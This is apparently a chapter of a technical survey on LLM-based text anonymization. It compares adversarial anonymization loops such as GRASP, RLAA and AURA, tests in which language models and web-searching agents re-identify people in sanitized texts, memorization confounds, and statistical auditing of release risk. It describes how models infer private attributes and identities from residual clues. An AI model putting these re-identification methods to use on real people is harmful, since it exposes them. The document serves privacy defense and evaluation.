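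GRASP costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o, but a full round takes 13.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.4 to 5.6 seconds for the commercial models. Its training covered only the eight attributes in SynthPAI. Hiding others, such as illness or political opinion, would require new training records, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh have not tested how the model handles such attributes without those records.

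## How adversarial anonymization fares against new attackers and attributes

An adversarial anonymization loop removes only the clues that its own attacker finds for the attributes on its list. A stronger attacker may later find clues that the first one missed. If the list for the ferry comment contained only age and location, the loop could also leave in the forty lambings, which point to the writer's job. The loop can ruin a text when its attacker flags clues that aren't there.

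### Incomplete attribute lists

Krčo and colleagues tested how much the list matters by running the loop on RAT-Bench, whose texts draw on fifteen identifiers. The table shows the share of people the final attacker re-identified for each list.

| Attributes on the loop's list | Plainly stated | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| All fifteen and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
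| A random five of the fifteen | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's default list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No sanitization | 100% | 98% | 32% |

The loop did far better on stated details than any of the twelve tools in the earlier comparison when it had the complete list of attributes. Given only five of them, it did worse than a single pass by the same model, GPT-4.1, using Anthropic's general-purpose prompt (26%, 58% and 19%). So repeated attacks don't make up for an incomplete list, and they cost much more to run.

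The loop seems to remove some details it wasn't instructed to remove. Each text states one direct identifier, and a random five of the fifteen would include it only a third of the time, yet the loop protected 56% of people whose details were plainly stated. Gaps in Presidio's list may not be the only reason it did so badly, because the list leaves out attributes such as occupation and education but covers names, phone numbers and most other direct identifiers.

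Listing ten unnecessary attributes did little harm by comparison. The rates in the table are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 people per run, so the rise from 2% to 8% would be three more people. A list that is too long is much safer than one that is too short, although each extra attribute can cause the loop to make more edits.

Another reason the 2% is a best case is that GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, played both roles in the loop and carried out the final attack, so the test doesn't cover clues that GPT-4.1 tends to miss.

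Putting an attribute on the list doesn't guarantee protection either. GRASP, the small model from the previous section, was tested on eight attributes, all of which were on its list. In its most private round on the harder texts, it cut the final attacker's accuracy from 89% to 21% for location and from 62% to 12% for occupation, but only from 52% to 46% for income. None of the other methods that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared did better on income. An attacker could probably achieve part of that 46% by guessing without the text.

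### False alarms

The loop edits the text wherever its attacker reports a clue, so it makes needless edits when the attacker reports clues that aren't there. Small models often make this mistake, which is a serious problem for anyone running the loop on their own hardware to keep the text private.

In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran the original loop on Llama 3 8B, a model small enough for a home computer. In one comment, a data scientist working from a flat in Dublin compared the sitting room to NASA's control centre, described a new chair and desk, and asked for tips on growing plants indoors. The loop's version opened with the statement that "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space", and it kept the request for plant tips but hardly anything else.

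Duan and colleagues use the term "ghost leak" for an inference that the attacker has invented or that reveals almost nothing. They explain the damage by calculating a price for each round:

price = utility lost in the round ÷ fall in the attacker's success rate

Suppose the first round lowers utility by 0.05 and the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points. The ratio of utility loss to the drop in success rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. If a later round lowers utility by another 0.05 but the success rate by only 0.1 points, the ratio is 50. Once the real clues are gone, the attacker keeps reporting leaks that don't exist and the anonymizer keeps editing, so the ratio rises without limit. Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when it was unsure did not prevent this.

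Their tool, RLAA, adds a third role, the arbitrator, between the attacker and the anonymizer. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker lists the attributes it can infer and explains how.
2. The arbitrator checks each inference against the text and rates it high, medium, low or invalid.
3. The anonymizer acts only on inferences rated high or medium. If there are none, the loop stops and returns the text unchanged.

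The same small model plays all three roles without extra training. The design relies on models being better at checking inferences than making them.

Duan and colleagues tested RLAA for up to ten rounds on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations and for up to three rounds on real Reddit posts in which people disclosed health conditions. For the health posts, the anonymizer acted only on inferences rated high. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, was the final attacker and also judged utility.

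| Version | Conversations: attack succeeds | Utility | Health posts: attack succeeds | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.4% | 1.00 | 49.4% | 1.00 |
| Loop on Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 0.73 | 15.9% | 0.82 |
| RLAA on Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 0.88 | 11.4% | 0.86 |
| Loop on DeepSeek | 20.6% | 0.83 | 16.6% | 0.91 |
| RLAA on DeepSeek | 20.9% | 0.92 | 14.3% | 0.91 |

On the conversations, the attacker succeeded slightly more often with the arbitrator, but utility fell less than half as much. For every 10 points of protection, utility fell by 0.11 with the Llama loop and by 0.05 with RLAA. On the health posts, RLAA protected better and preserved more utility, though it isn't obvious why more selective editing should hide more.

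The DeepSeek loop also lost considerable utility on the conversations, so a larger model reduces over-editing but doesn't eliminate it. The Llama rows are the fairer test of privacy because in the other two rows DeepSeek was attacking its own rewrites. The comparison on the conversations was similar when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek as attacker and judge. GPT-4o inferred 22.4% of attributes after RLAA and 19.9% after the Llama loop, and rated their utility at 0.84 and 0.61, respectively.

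Varying which ratings trigger an edit gives the best evidence that false alarms cause the damage. On the conversations, editing only for high ratings gave a utility of 0.90 but let the attacker succeed 29.6% of the time. Adding medium ratings gave the results in the table. Adding low ratings too reduced utility to 0.84 without further improving privacy (the attacker succeeded 22.4% of the time).

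Human annotators checked 200 of the arbitrator's decisions. With Llama, the arbitrator wrongly dismissed under 5% of the genuine leaks, but about 40% of the leaks it acted on were not genuine, which led to many needless edits. It also roughly doubled the running time per conversation, to more than three minutes.

RLAA's arbitrator judges whether the text supports a guess, not whether the guess is correct. If the text points clearly to the wrong age, the anonymizer should still remove the clue. This is consistent with GRASP, which worked best when its training penalized every confident guess, right or wrong.

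A more serious concern is that a small arbitrator may dismiss a clue that a stronger attacker could use. DeepSeek's results suggest that this was rare, but DeepSeek had only the text. A small model may judge an odd detail about someone's job to be harmless when a web search for it could reveal the person's name.

### Attackers that search the web

Wen and Li point out that earlier evaluations of adversarial anonymization used only attackers without web search. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces AURA, a tool meant to protect text against attackers that can search. These attackers can use details that fit none of the eight usual attributes, such as a scientist's choice of instrument or the order of steps in an experiment.

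The obvious solution is to put a search agent inside the loop, but this would be slow and expensive. AURA may check five rewrites and four finished candidates for each text, which makes nine attacks. In Li's earlier study of the interviews that Anthropic published, an attack took about four minutes and cost up to $0.50. At those rates, nine attacks on each of the 1,250 interviews would take 750 hours of running time and could cost about $5,600. AURA instead runs the search agent once per text, to find out what needs hiding, and uses an ordinary model for the remaining checks:

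1. **Widen.** The search agent tries to identify the person from the original text and reports which details matched. A model turns these details into broader categories, such as research area or software used, and adds them to the eight usual attributes. Another prompt records what a researcher would want to keep.
2. **Mask.** The original loop rewrites the text for up to five rounds, using the wider list. AURA compares the result with the original and masks every passage that changed.
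3. **Reconstruct.** A model writes four sets of replacements for the masked passages. It cannot touch the rest of the text.
4. **Select.** AURA attacks the four candidates with an ordinary model. It sets aside any that are too specific on more than two of five points, such as occupation or region, and picks the one that leaks least. If two leak equally, it picks the one that preserves more research value.

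The prompt for the specificity check includes examples that are too specific ("teaches cooking classes at a local Italian supermarket chain"), at the right level ("works in food education and catering"), and too vague ("works in a service industry").

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of the Anthropic interviews. They chose these because a search agent had already traced each one to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Experts checked the matches, but no participant confirmed them. Three search agents then attacked the sanitized versions. The table shows how many interviewees each agent identified and how much utility remained.

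| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Original loop, GPT-4.1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes, GPT-4.1 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, wider list, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA, wider list, Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 7 | 0 | 76.0% |
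| AURA, wider list, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The original loop was much safer than Presidio, even though it wasn't designed for search agents. But it still left about a fifth of the interviewees identifiable, and AURA with the wider list cut that share by roughly half or more. Surprisingly, the detailed prompt for a single rewrite, which specified what to preserve as well as what to remove, left about twice as many people identifiable as the short prompt.

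The rows for GPT-4.1 separate the effect of AURA's masking and reconstruction from the effect of its wider attribute list. With the same eight attributes, the three agents made 33 identifications after the original loop and 32 after AURA, so masking and reconstruction added almost no privacy, but they preserved more utility (72.7% against 66.3%). Widening the list then cut identifications from 32 to 10 with almost no loss of utility. The effect was smaller with the two Qwen models, where identifications fell from 18 and 20 to 11 each. With only 53 interviews, differences of a few people could easily be chance, and a later section gives the confidence limits.

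Li and colleagues measured utility as the share of fact pairs that survive anonymization. They paired every background fact about a person, such as being a health services researcher, with every fact from the same interview about how that person uses AI. They used pairs because researchers often want to know which people use AI in which ways. A pair counts as preserved only if a language model judges that a reader could still recover both facts. For example, an interview with four background facts and ten AI facts has 40 pairs. If three background facts and nine AI facts survive, 27 pairs are preserved, or 68%.

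AURA with the wider list preserved 96% to 98% of the AI facts but only 70% to 75% of the background facts. So most of the lost utility was background information, which is also what identifies people. The loss would be very small for someone studying how professionals use AI but much larger for someone comparing professions.

Human readers also judged that 13% of the AURA-rewritten passages they assessed introduced something false. One rewrite described a participant who was close to finishing a doctorate as having recently finished a research project.

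A method based on differential privacy reduced identifications to zero at its strictest setting but preserved none of the fact pairs. At its loosest setting, it preserved 59% of the pairs and the agents identified four to ten people, both worse results than with AURA's wider list.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the searching that widened the list for the two Qwen versions, so all three final attackers were new to the sanitizer. For the GPT-4.1 version, only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were new. GPT-5.4-mini identified six people and Gemini 3 Flash identified none, so the low numbers don't depend on AURA's prior exposure to the attacker.

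The final attackers were new models, but they had the same instructions as the search agent that widened the list. Li and colleagues had also selected interviews in which such an attack could identify the person, so the widening step usually had a successful identification to draw on. If today's search agent failed to identify someone, AURA would have less to add to the list, and a better agent might later identify that person from details AURA left in.

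### Choosing held-out attackers and attributes

A held-out attacker must be a model that was not used to write the attribute list, rewrite the text, choose between candidates or train the sanitizer. Using another model family is safer than using a newer version of the same model, because the newer version may miss the same clues. The instructions and search tools should also differ, which they did not fully do in the AURA test.

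The test texts also need to be hard enough to expose flaws. When GRASP's training penalized only correct guesses, it learned to disguise clues. This flaw barely showed on ordinary comments, where the held-out attacker inferred 25.2% of attributes, compared with 23.4% when GRASP was trained with the full score. The gap was about three times as large on the harder texts, so a tester using only ordinary comments would probably have passed the faulty version.

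Testers should choose the strongest attacker by trying several on text with little or no sanitization, because a model's size or name is a poor guide to its strength. In the AURA table, GPT-5.4-mini identified more people than GPT-5.1 after every treatment. The gap was largest with Presidio, the weakest sanitizer, where GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 people and GPT-5.1 identified 26. With the original loop, the counts were 12 and 11.

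The number of people whom at least one attacker identifies is again what matters. For AURA on Qwen3.5-35B, the three agents separately identified two, seven and two people, so together they identified between seven and eleven different people. Repeating each attack also helps. When Li and colleagues reran attacks on 17 interviews per agent on the same day, the outcome changed for no interviews with GPT-5.1, one with GPT-5.4-mini and two with Gemini.

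Rankings of sanitizers tend to hold up better against new attackers than re-identification rates do. GRASP balanced privacy and utility better than SEAL under all three models that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh used as attacker and judge, although SEAL's score on ordinary comments ranged from 0.29 to 0.37 across those models. Small differences between sanitizers are less dependable. With GPT-4.1 and the same eight attributes, AURA left fewer people identifiable than the original loop when GPT-5.1 attacked (8 versus 11), but more when GPT-5.4-mini did (14 versus 12). A hospital deciding whether to release its notes needs to know the rate itself, so it has more reason than a researcher comparing two tools to test with several attackers.

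Testers should also hold out some attributes. For example, they could give the anonymization loop ten of fifteen attributes, have the final attacker try to infer all fifteen, and score the two groups separately. If the ten are well hidden and the other five are not, the protection depends on listing the right attributes in advance. Repeating the test with a different five left out would show which omissions matter most. For text that will be public, at least one attacker should try to identify the person without a list of attributes, since nobody can list every detail that a search engine might match.

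An attacker is no longer held out once developers use its results to improve the sanitizer. If a search agent identifies seven people and the developers add new categories to the list in response, they need a different agent and different interviews to test whether the change worked.

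## Whether attack tests measure the text or what the model already knew

A held-out attacker was not used to develop the sanitizer, but its training data may have included the original text or other information about the person described. If a language model names the subject of a masked biography, this counts against the sanitizer only if the model inferred the name from the remaining clues rather than recalling the original from its training data.

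Ochs and Habernal argue that published attacks have not separated the two. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An attack shows that a sanitizer failed only if the attacker got the hidden details from what the sanitizer left in the text.
2. In the published attacks, the attacker had another route to the answer. The press had reported the case, the person was famous, or the model had trained on the original.
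3. No sanitizer can close that route, because it can only change the text it is given.
4. The published success rates therefore exaggerate how weak sanitizers are.

They think models probably can infer some hidden details from context, but they object that nobody has shown this cleanly. They don't conclude that sanitizers are safe. The third step in their examples deserves attention because changing the text sometimes did make the attack harder.

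### Court rulings and celebrities

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tried to re-identify people in rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which masks their names. They identified the people in seven rulings by hand, using details such as the file number or the length of a prison sentence to find newspaper reports. They then collected about 100 related articles per ruling and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. For each ruling, a search program picked the five passages that best matched a summary of the case, and GPT-4 read them alongside the summary. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people but gave only one full name. Without the articles, no model identified anyone.

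Ochs and Habernal object that masking could not have protected these names because they were already public. That is true of the names, but a ruling usually contains details that newspapers leave out, and an attacker who links the ruling to the news coverage learns those as well. The match also depended on details in the ruling, so blurring them would have made matching harder. Re-identification has also caused real harm. Over a decade, people in Switzerland made at least 18 requests to change their names after somebody had re-identified them as convicts.

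In a much larger test on court-masked rulings, without news articles, the only successes came from two small models trained on legal text, which identified a single person in 7,673 rulings. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases. That conclusion was too reassuring, because they tested GPT-4 on only 50 of these rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text. They suspect that its privacy training was responsible.

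The celebrity test is an easier target for the critique. Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, used 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities, including Adele and David Beckham. A sanitizer called Textwash had replaced the identifying details with tags. GPT-3.5 named the right person on its first guess in 784 cases (72.6%), while human readers in an earlier experiment had managed 26%. (Ochs and Habernal give the model's figure as 59% and describe the texts as rewritten Wikipedia biographies. In the published paper, 200 participants wrote them.)

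These people were certainly in the model's training data, and the model was prompted to look for a celebrity, which greatly shrinks the anonymity set. Ochs and Habernal add that the score depends on who the person is. After sanitization removes the details, a description of a feminist actress known for a film franchise fits both Emma Watson and Angelina Jolie. A model that always guesses Watson succeeds if the text was about her and fails if it was about Jolie, even though the sanitized text is the same in both cases.

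Still, the model's prior knowledge can't fully explain its success, because that success varied with how the text was sanitized. When Patsakis and Lykousas filled the gaps with false details, GPT-3.5 identified nobody until they told it to ignore anything that looked falsified, and then it identified 50.4%. They also went back to the originals of the 784 descriptions it had solved and deleted whatever the model flagged as identifying, after which it recognized only 459. Better sanitizing helps even when the attacker already has a lot of information about the person, though it may not help enough.

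### Models that had read the originals

The critique applies most strongly to *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, by Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 on unmasked court cases, emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, then tested whether it could restore masked names in the same texts. The best attack restored 18% of names in the court cases and 15% in the emails. When they trained the model on scrubbed court cases instead, it restored none.

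So the names came from the model's memory of the originals. The zero slightly overstates how well the scrubber worked, because Lukas and colleagues used the same software to scrub names and to choose which names to test, so names it missed did not count. But their experiment was mainly about a different danger, in which a company trains a writing assistant on private emails and then lets outsiders use it. They used the masked sentence only to query the model, so the result is weak evidence of how well masking protects a published text.

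The biographies that Morris and colleagues masked are harder to judge. Their models identified some people even with at least 95% of the words masked. Morris and colleagues attribute this to word counts and punctuation, which the masks left intact. Ochs and Habernal think it much more likely that the models had memorized the sentence structure of the original articles, since the underlying language models had been trained on Wikipedia.

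Morris and colleagues considered memorization and thought it unlikely. The biographies in the test were not among those used to train the matching models, and accuracy before that training was 0%. The 0% is weak evidence, because a model could have memorized the biographies and still fail before it was trained to match them to people. Replacing each run of masks with a single mask would not settle the question either, since it would both remove the word counts and disrupt any memorized sentence structure. Biographies written after the language models' original training would be a much better test.

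An attacker's knowledge of related texts can also raise its score. When Charpentier and Lison gave their attacker every court judgment except the one under attack, it recovered the name of a Polish government agent who appeared in many of the others. Ochs and Habernal say that annotators should not have marked a public official's name as private.

### A test on unfamiliar material

Ochs and Habernal then ran their own attack on texts that the model was unlikely to have seen. They used gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, so its training data could not have included anything written after that date.

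One set of texts was transcripts of 41 travel videos uploaded to YouTube in the following two months, each with fewer than 100 views. The other was 28 Czech court notices from October 2018. Czech courts post such notices online and remove the links within 30 days, but these files had stayed on the server, and Ochs and Habernal found them by luck. They translated the notices into English, masked both sets with Presidio and a separate entity model, and gave gpt-oss-120b three guesses per mask, counting only exact matches as correct.

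| Type of detail | Travel videos | Court notices |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 19.1% of 1,120 | 5.5% of 805 |
| Locations | 19.4% of 747 | 11.9% of 294 |
| Organizations | 13.9% of 151 | 3.7% of 190 |
| People's names | 15.5% of 110 | 0.8% of 243 |
| Nationalities, religions and political groups | 29.4% of 102 | 0% of 2 |
| Dates and times | 25.0% of 4 | 0% of 23 |

The model recovered no phone numbers, email addresses or web addresses. Recovery also varied widely between documents, from nothing in 10 of the videos and 11 of the notices to about 51% of the masked details in the worst video and 36% in the worst notice.

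Ochs and Habernal had the model list the clues it used, and many were details the masking software had missed. The 0.8% for names in the court notices amounts to two names. Ochs and Habernal attribute these successes to repeated mentions. In one notice, a name appeared three times in the same stock sentence, and the software masked it only twice. Measuring entity recall would have exposed that failure without any attack.

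Most of the names the attack recovered from the videos were not private. They included Buddha, Monty Python and the medieval Japanese writer Murasaki Shikibu, which the software had masked as it would any other name. The attack never recovered a video creator's name from the creator's introduction.

The model could make some guesses without clues from the text. For a masked name in a court notice, it suggested common Czech names such as Jan Novák. None was right, but someone named Jan Novák would have looked badly exposed in this test, even though many people share that name. Ochs and Habernal did not measure how often the model would have been right without the text, so some of the recovered locations may be guesses of this kind, since "Prague" is an obvious answer for a Czech court. However, exact matching hid some successes. The model's guesses of "New York City", "NYC" and "Manhattan"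 for one masked "New York" were all counted as wrong.

In that video, the masking software had left in a visit to the "I Love NY gift shop" and a place full of giant billboards and crowds. Ochs and Habernal count guesses based on such descriptions as a form of leakage from training, because the model's training data covered Times Square. That category is too broad, because every inference needs some general knowledge, including the one from a left shark to Glendale, Arizona. If knowing what Times Square looks like disqualified an attacker, no attack could count as evidence against a sanitizer. Ochs and Habernal's experiment is therefore stronger evidence that masking fails, at least for places, than they acknowledge.

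### German court verdicts

Attackers can recall much less about ordinary people. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) describes a German project to anonymize court verdicts automatically. Six people attacked ten district-court verdicts, with 35 minutes for each. The researchers had chosen verdicts with many risky quasi-identifiers, but nobody identified a natural person.

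The attackers identified an insurance company from the format of a case reference, and a city from its published rent index. They also produced many false matches, including a press report of a similar accident that happened exactly one month before or after the real one.

The project also tested 17 published verdicts from more prominent cases, in which earlier work had already found weaknesses. Annotators replaced the identifying details with realistic substitutes. Attacks still succeeded on a few, mostly because the press had covered those cases.

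These results fit Ochs and Habernal's argument well, but ten verdicts is a small sample and 35 minutes is a short time. The attackers were also human, and an agent can run many more searches in that time, although it too can only find what is online. Less thorough masking protects people much less. In a 2023 experiment by Deuber, Keuchen and Christin that Evert also describes, 54 law students attacked 50 verdicts as German courts had published them. They confirmed many identifications, often because the court had not masked the relevant details or had left people's initials.

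### Judging the tool and judging the release

A court deciding whether to publish a ruling has to allow for attackers who have read about the case in the news. Both the GDPR and the ICO's motivated intruder test take such public sources into account. An attacker's prior knowledge can therefore be part of the risk of publishing even when it is a flaw in a test of the software.

Patsakis and Lykousas had this kind of risk in mind. They imagine two organizations that share some clients and exchange sanitized files. One trains a model on its own client records and uses it to recognize people in the other's files. They chose celebrities because GPT's training data probably included text about them, much as that model's training data would include the clients' records. Their 72.6% result is thus a reasonable warning about attackers who already know a great deal about their targets, but a poor estimate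 of the risk to people they don't know.

How much the prior knowledge matters depends on what it is:

| What the attacker already knew | Example | Does success count against the sanitizer? | Is it part of the risk of release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | A model trained on the unmasked emails | No | Only if a real attacker could have the text or such a model |
| The person | A celebrity, or a defendant in the news | Partly, if removable details made the match possible | Yes, if the text adds anything new |
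| The world in general | What Times Square looks like | Yes | Yes |

If a model identifies a film star from a hospital note, it may have had only public information about the star beforehand, but the diagnosis was not public. The hospital should count the release as a failure, whether or not any software could have prevented the identification.

### Controls for memory and search

Running the same attack under different conditions can show where its success comes from. Suppose a court tests 100 older verdicts and 100 similar ones issued after the model's training ended:

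| Condition | People identified per 100 |
|---|---|
| No text | 1 |
| New verdicts, sanitized, no search | 4 |
| Older verdicts, sanitized, no search | 12 |
| Older verdicts, sanitized, with search | 30 |

In this invented example, blind guessing accounts for one identification and inference from the text for about three more. Another eight probably come from the model's memory of older cases, and search adds 18. The court should worry about all 30. The software's developers should start with the three inferred from the text, then read the search records for the 18 to see which details led the agent to the right page. This breakdown, which comes from subtraction, is only approximate because search might also have found some of the people the model remembered.

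The text-free baseline for names should include the obvious guesses. Nyffenegger and colleagues compared their models on masked Wikipedia articles with two programs, one that guessed random names and one that guessed the most common English names. Some of the models did worse than the guessing.

Lukas and colleagues used a stricter version, discarding every name that GPT-2 could already predict before it had seen the private texts. This removes lucky guesses but can also remove real leaks. In their example, an Ohio resident called Jim Carrey is convicted of embezzlement, and the test discards his name because GPT-2 could already predict the actor's name. Reporting results with and without such cases avoids the problem.

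A tester can switch off the search tool, or remove the library of background documents, and leave everything else the same. Wen and Li did this with AgentDoxx, and three of the models they tested still named many people from memory. Charpentier and Lison varied the background documents more gradually, using four libraries that range from nothing to the original text. A low score without search is informative only if the model attempted to identify people, and it is doubtful that GPT-4 did so on the Swiss rulings.

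A model can't have memorized text written after its training ended, though it may have learned about the person from older text. Testers using such text need to be certain when training ended, which is easier with downloadable weights than with a commercial service whose provider can change the model. They also need to turn search off or keep it from finding the original page. The texts go out of date because the next model may have been trained on them.

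When new text isn't available, paraphrasing old text is a partial substitute. Nyffenegger and colleagues had a model paraphrase their masked Wikipedia articles, then gave five of the better open models five guesses at each name. Given the first 1,000 characters, the models got part of the name right for 35% of people from the original wording and 33% from the paraphrase. Given eight sentences of each version, the figures were 33% and 28%, but the paraphrased sentences were about a third shorter and so contained less information. The models evidently relied much more on recognizing the person described than on recognizing the wording.

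### Synthetic and private test data

Controls reduce the effect of a model's prior knowledge on test results, but Ochs and Habernal maintain that only testing on private text can eliminate it. Public medical datasets have usually been de-identified already, so they lack the original identifiers needed to check an attack's guesses. Outsiders cannot check what a commercial model was trained on, and models with fully public training data are weaker at re-identification.

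Synthetic text seems an obvious alternative, since the tester knows every answer and no real person is at risk. Ochs and Habernal have three main objections:

- The model that writes the text may repeat real people's details from its own training data.
- Synthetic text may lack the connections between private details and ordinary wording that an attacker would exploit in real text. This would make a sanitizer look safer than it is.
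- The writing model and the attacking model may share habits. If both favour "James Smith" as an American name, the attacker will guess it correctly for no good reason, and the sanitizer will look worse than it is.

The first and third objections are largely avoidable. A program can draw the private details at random or from population statistics, as RAT-Bench does, so that the language model writes only the text around them. It also helps to use different model families for writing and attacking, and running the attack without the text shows how many shared guesses remain. Ochs and Habernal go too far when they call synthetic text "again public data", because a model can't have memorized a randomly generated phone number.

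The missing connections are a more serious problem. Real patients mention details that no one would think to put in a prompt, and those details may identify them. Generating the text with differential privacy doesn't help, because it tends to make the text less coherent. AgentDoxx is a useful compromise for testing releases because it uses new interviews about real people, though a model still generated what each person says.

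Private text has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Companies and public institutions rarely share it, and those that do may require researchers to work on site and restrict what they publish. Ochs and Habernal asked their university's ethics board for permission to use leaked documents. The board refused because the people concerned had not consented and because a successful attack could expose people in texts that others had already published. It suggested using synthetic data. Ochs and Habernal reply that security researchers routinely publish attacks on encryption so that others can fix the weaknesses, although nobody can withdraw a sanitized text once it is public.

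They conclude that public researchers currently can't test sanitizers in a transparent, reproducible and trustworthy way. That is fair if it means letting anyone rerun the test on the same data, but researchers can get trustworthy answers without seeing the private data. The Swiss court checked Nyffenegger and colleagues' guesses against names that only it knew, and Google did the same for the search dataset. Outsiders can inspect the attack but have to trust the data holder's count.

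A hospital that wants to release its own notes is in a better position than a university researcher, because it already has the private text and the answers. Its main difficulty is finding a strong attack model that it may lawfully use. As with the anonymization loop, the original notes may have to stay on site, and the hospital's own model may be weaker than a real attacker's. The hospital could measure that gap by running a local model and a commercial one on synthetic notes, then test the real notes with the local model.

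## What a passed test proves: confidence limits and formal guarantees

An attacker that fails on every text in a test may still succeed on the next one, and a different attacker may succeed on the texts already tested. Simple statistics can put a limit on the risk from untested texts. Untested attackers are a much harder problem, and formal guarantees solve only part of it.

### How many clean trials are enough

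Suppose an attacker tries to identify the people in n texts and fails every time. If its true success rate on such texts is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 interviews, and Gemini 3 Flash identified nobody in two of the rewritten versions of the set. For each version, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the re-identification rate is 1 − 0.05¹ᐟ⁵³, or 5.5%. At that rate, a hospital releasing 10,000 similar texts would expose about 550 people.

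The same equation gives the number of clean trials a tester needs, n = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For more than 30 trials, three divided by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication.

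The limit applies only to the attacker in the test. GPT-5.4-mini identified seven people, or 13%, in one of the versions where Gemini had identified no one. That is more than twice the upper limit calculated from Gemini's failures. The upper limit for GPT-5.4-mini is about 23%.

The trials must also be independent, and the tested texts must resemble those the holder wants to release. If 299 letters concern only 30 patients, the number of independent trials is closer to 30 than to 299. The AURA rates would be too high as estimates for interviewees in general, because the sample contained only interviews an agent had already traced.

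### Average risk and the worst cases

Two collections of 10,000 letters, one per patient, can have the same average risk of identification even if the risk to individual patients differs. In the first, every patient has a 0.1% chance of being identified. In the second, ten patients are certain to be identified and the rest are safe. A hospital releasing the second collection could prevent every identification by withholding ten letters, if it knew which ones.

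A random sample is a poor way to find them. A sample of 299 letters would miss all ten about 74% of the time, and the hospital would then correctly report that the average rate was probably below 1%.

The hospital should therefore also attack the letters that look riskiest, such as those about people with rare jobs or cases that reached the press. It should report those results separately, since a sample chosen for its risk can't be used to estimate the average risk. The worst cases can be far from the average, as they were in Ochs and Habernal's travel videos.

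### Conformal privacy auditing

Most attack tests record whether the attacker's first guess was right. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, instead produce a list of candidates for each document. The list contains the right person with a probability the auditor chooses, such as 95%. The method has four steps:

1. **Declare the attacker.** The auditor fixes the model, its instructions, its background information and the pool of people it can choose from.
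2. **Calibrate.** The attacker runs on documents whose subjects the auditor knows, and gives every candidate a probability. The document's score is the probability of the right person plus that of everyone else the attacker rated at least as likely.
3. **Find the cutoff.** The auditor sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
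4. **Build the list.** For a new document, the auditor scores each candidate as if that candidate were the right person, and keeps those at or below the cutoff.

With 99 calibration documents and an error rate of 5%, the cutoff is the 95th lowest score, which in this example is 0.90. The attacker reads a new message and gives Ruth Calder a probability of 60%, and three other vets 25%, 10% and 5%. Their scores are the running totals, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. Only Calder and the second vet score below the cutoff, so the list contains those two.

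The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new document is the same kind as the 99, the right person's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the attacker's probabilities are badly wrong. If a commercial model doesn't provide its probabilities, the auditor can ask it to choose from the pool many times and count its answers.

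The 95% is an average over documents, so the list could include the right person every time for ordinary patients but only half the time for a small, unusual group.

### What large and small candidate sets mean

Huang and colleagues tested the method on several collections, including the human rights judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. The pool contained all 1,268 cases, and the target was 95%.

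| Attacker's information about each case | First guess right | Right case in the set | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case data | 5.2% | 92.9% | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1 |
| Keywords, with a model adding search clues | 71.5% | 97.0% | 20 |
| Case text | 99.4% | 99.4% | 1 |

A set of one is a clear warning, because the attacker can pick out the person and will nearly always be right. But an outsider would seldom have keywords or text from the case, so these rows describe an unusually well-informed attacker.

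A large candidate set is much weaker evidence of anonymity than its size suggests. With only basic case data, the typical set was the entire pool, yet the attacker's first guess was right for about one case in 19, compared with one in 1,268 for random guessing. The gap was even wider for descriptions of fictional people, where the first guess was right half the time although the median set held about 170 of roughly 400 candidates.

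This can happen because the list has to be long enough to include the right person even in hard cases. The attackers also assigned nearly equal probabilities to the candidates. On a set of Wikipedia biographies, for example, the cutoff was 0.277 and the median set held 264 of 1,000 candidates, so the sets probably all held about the same share of the pool. Huang and colleagues suggest reviewing the documents with the smallest sets first, which is sensible in principle, but sets this similar in size would hardly distinguish the exposed documents from the safe ones.

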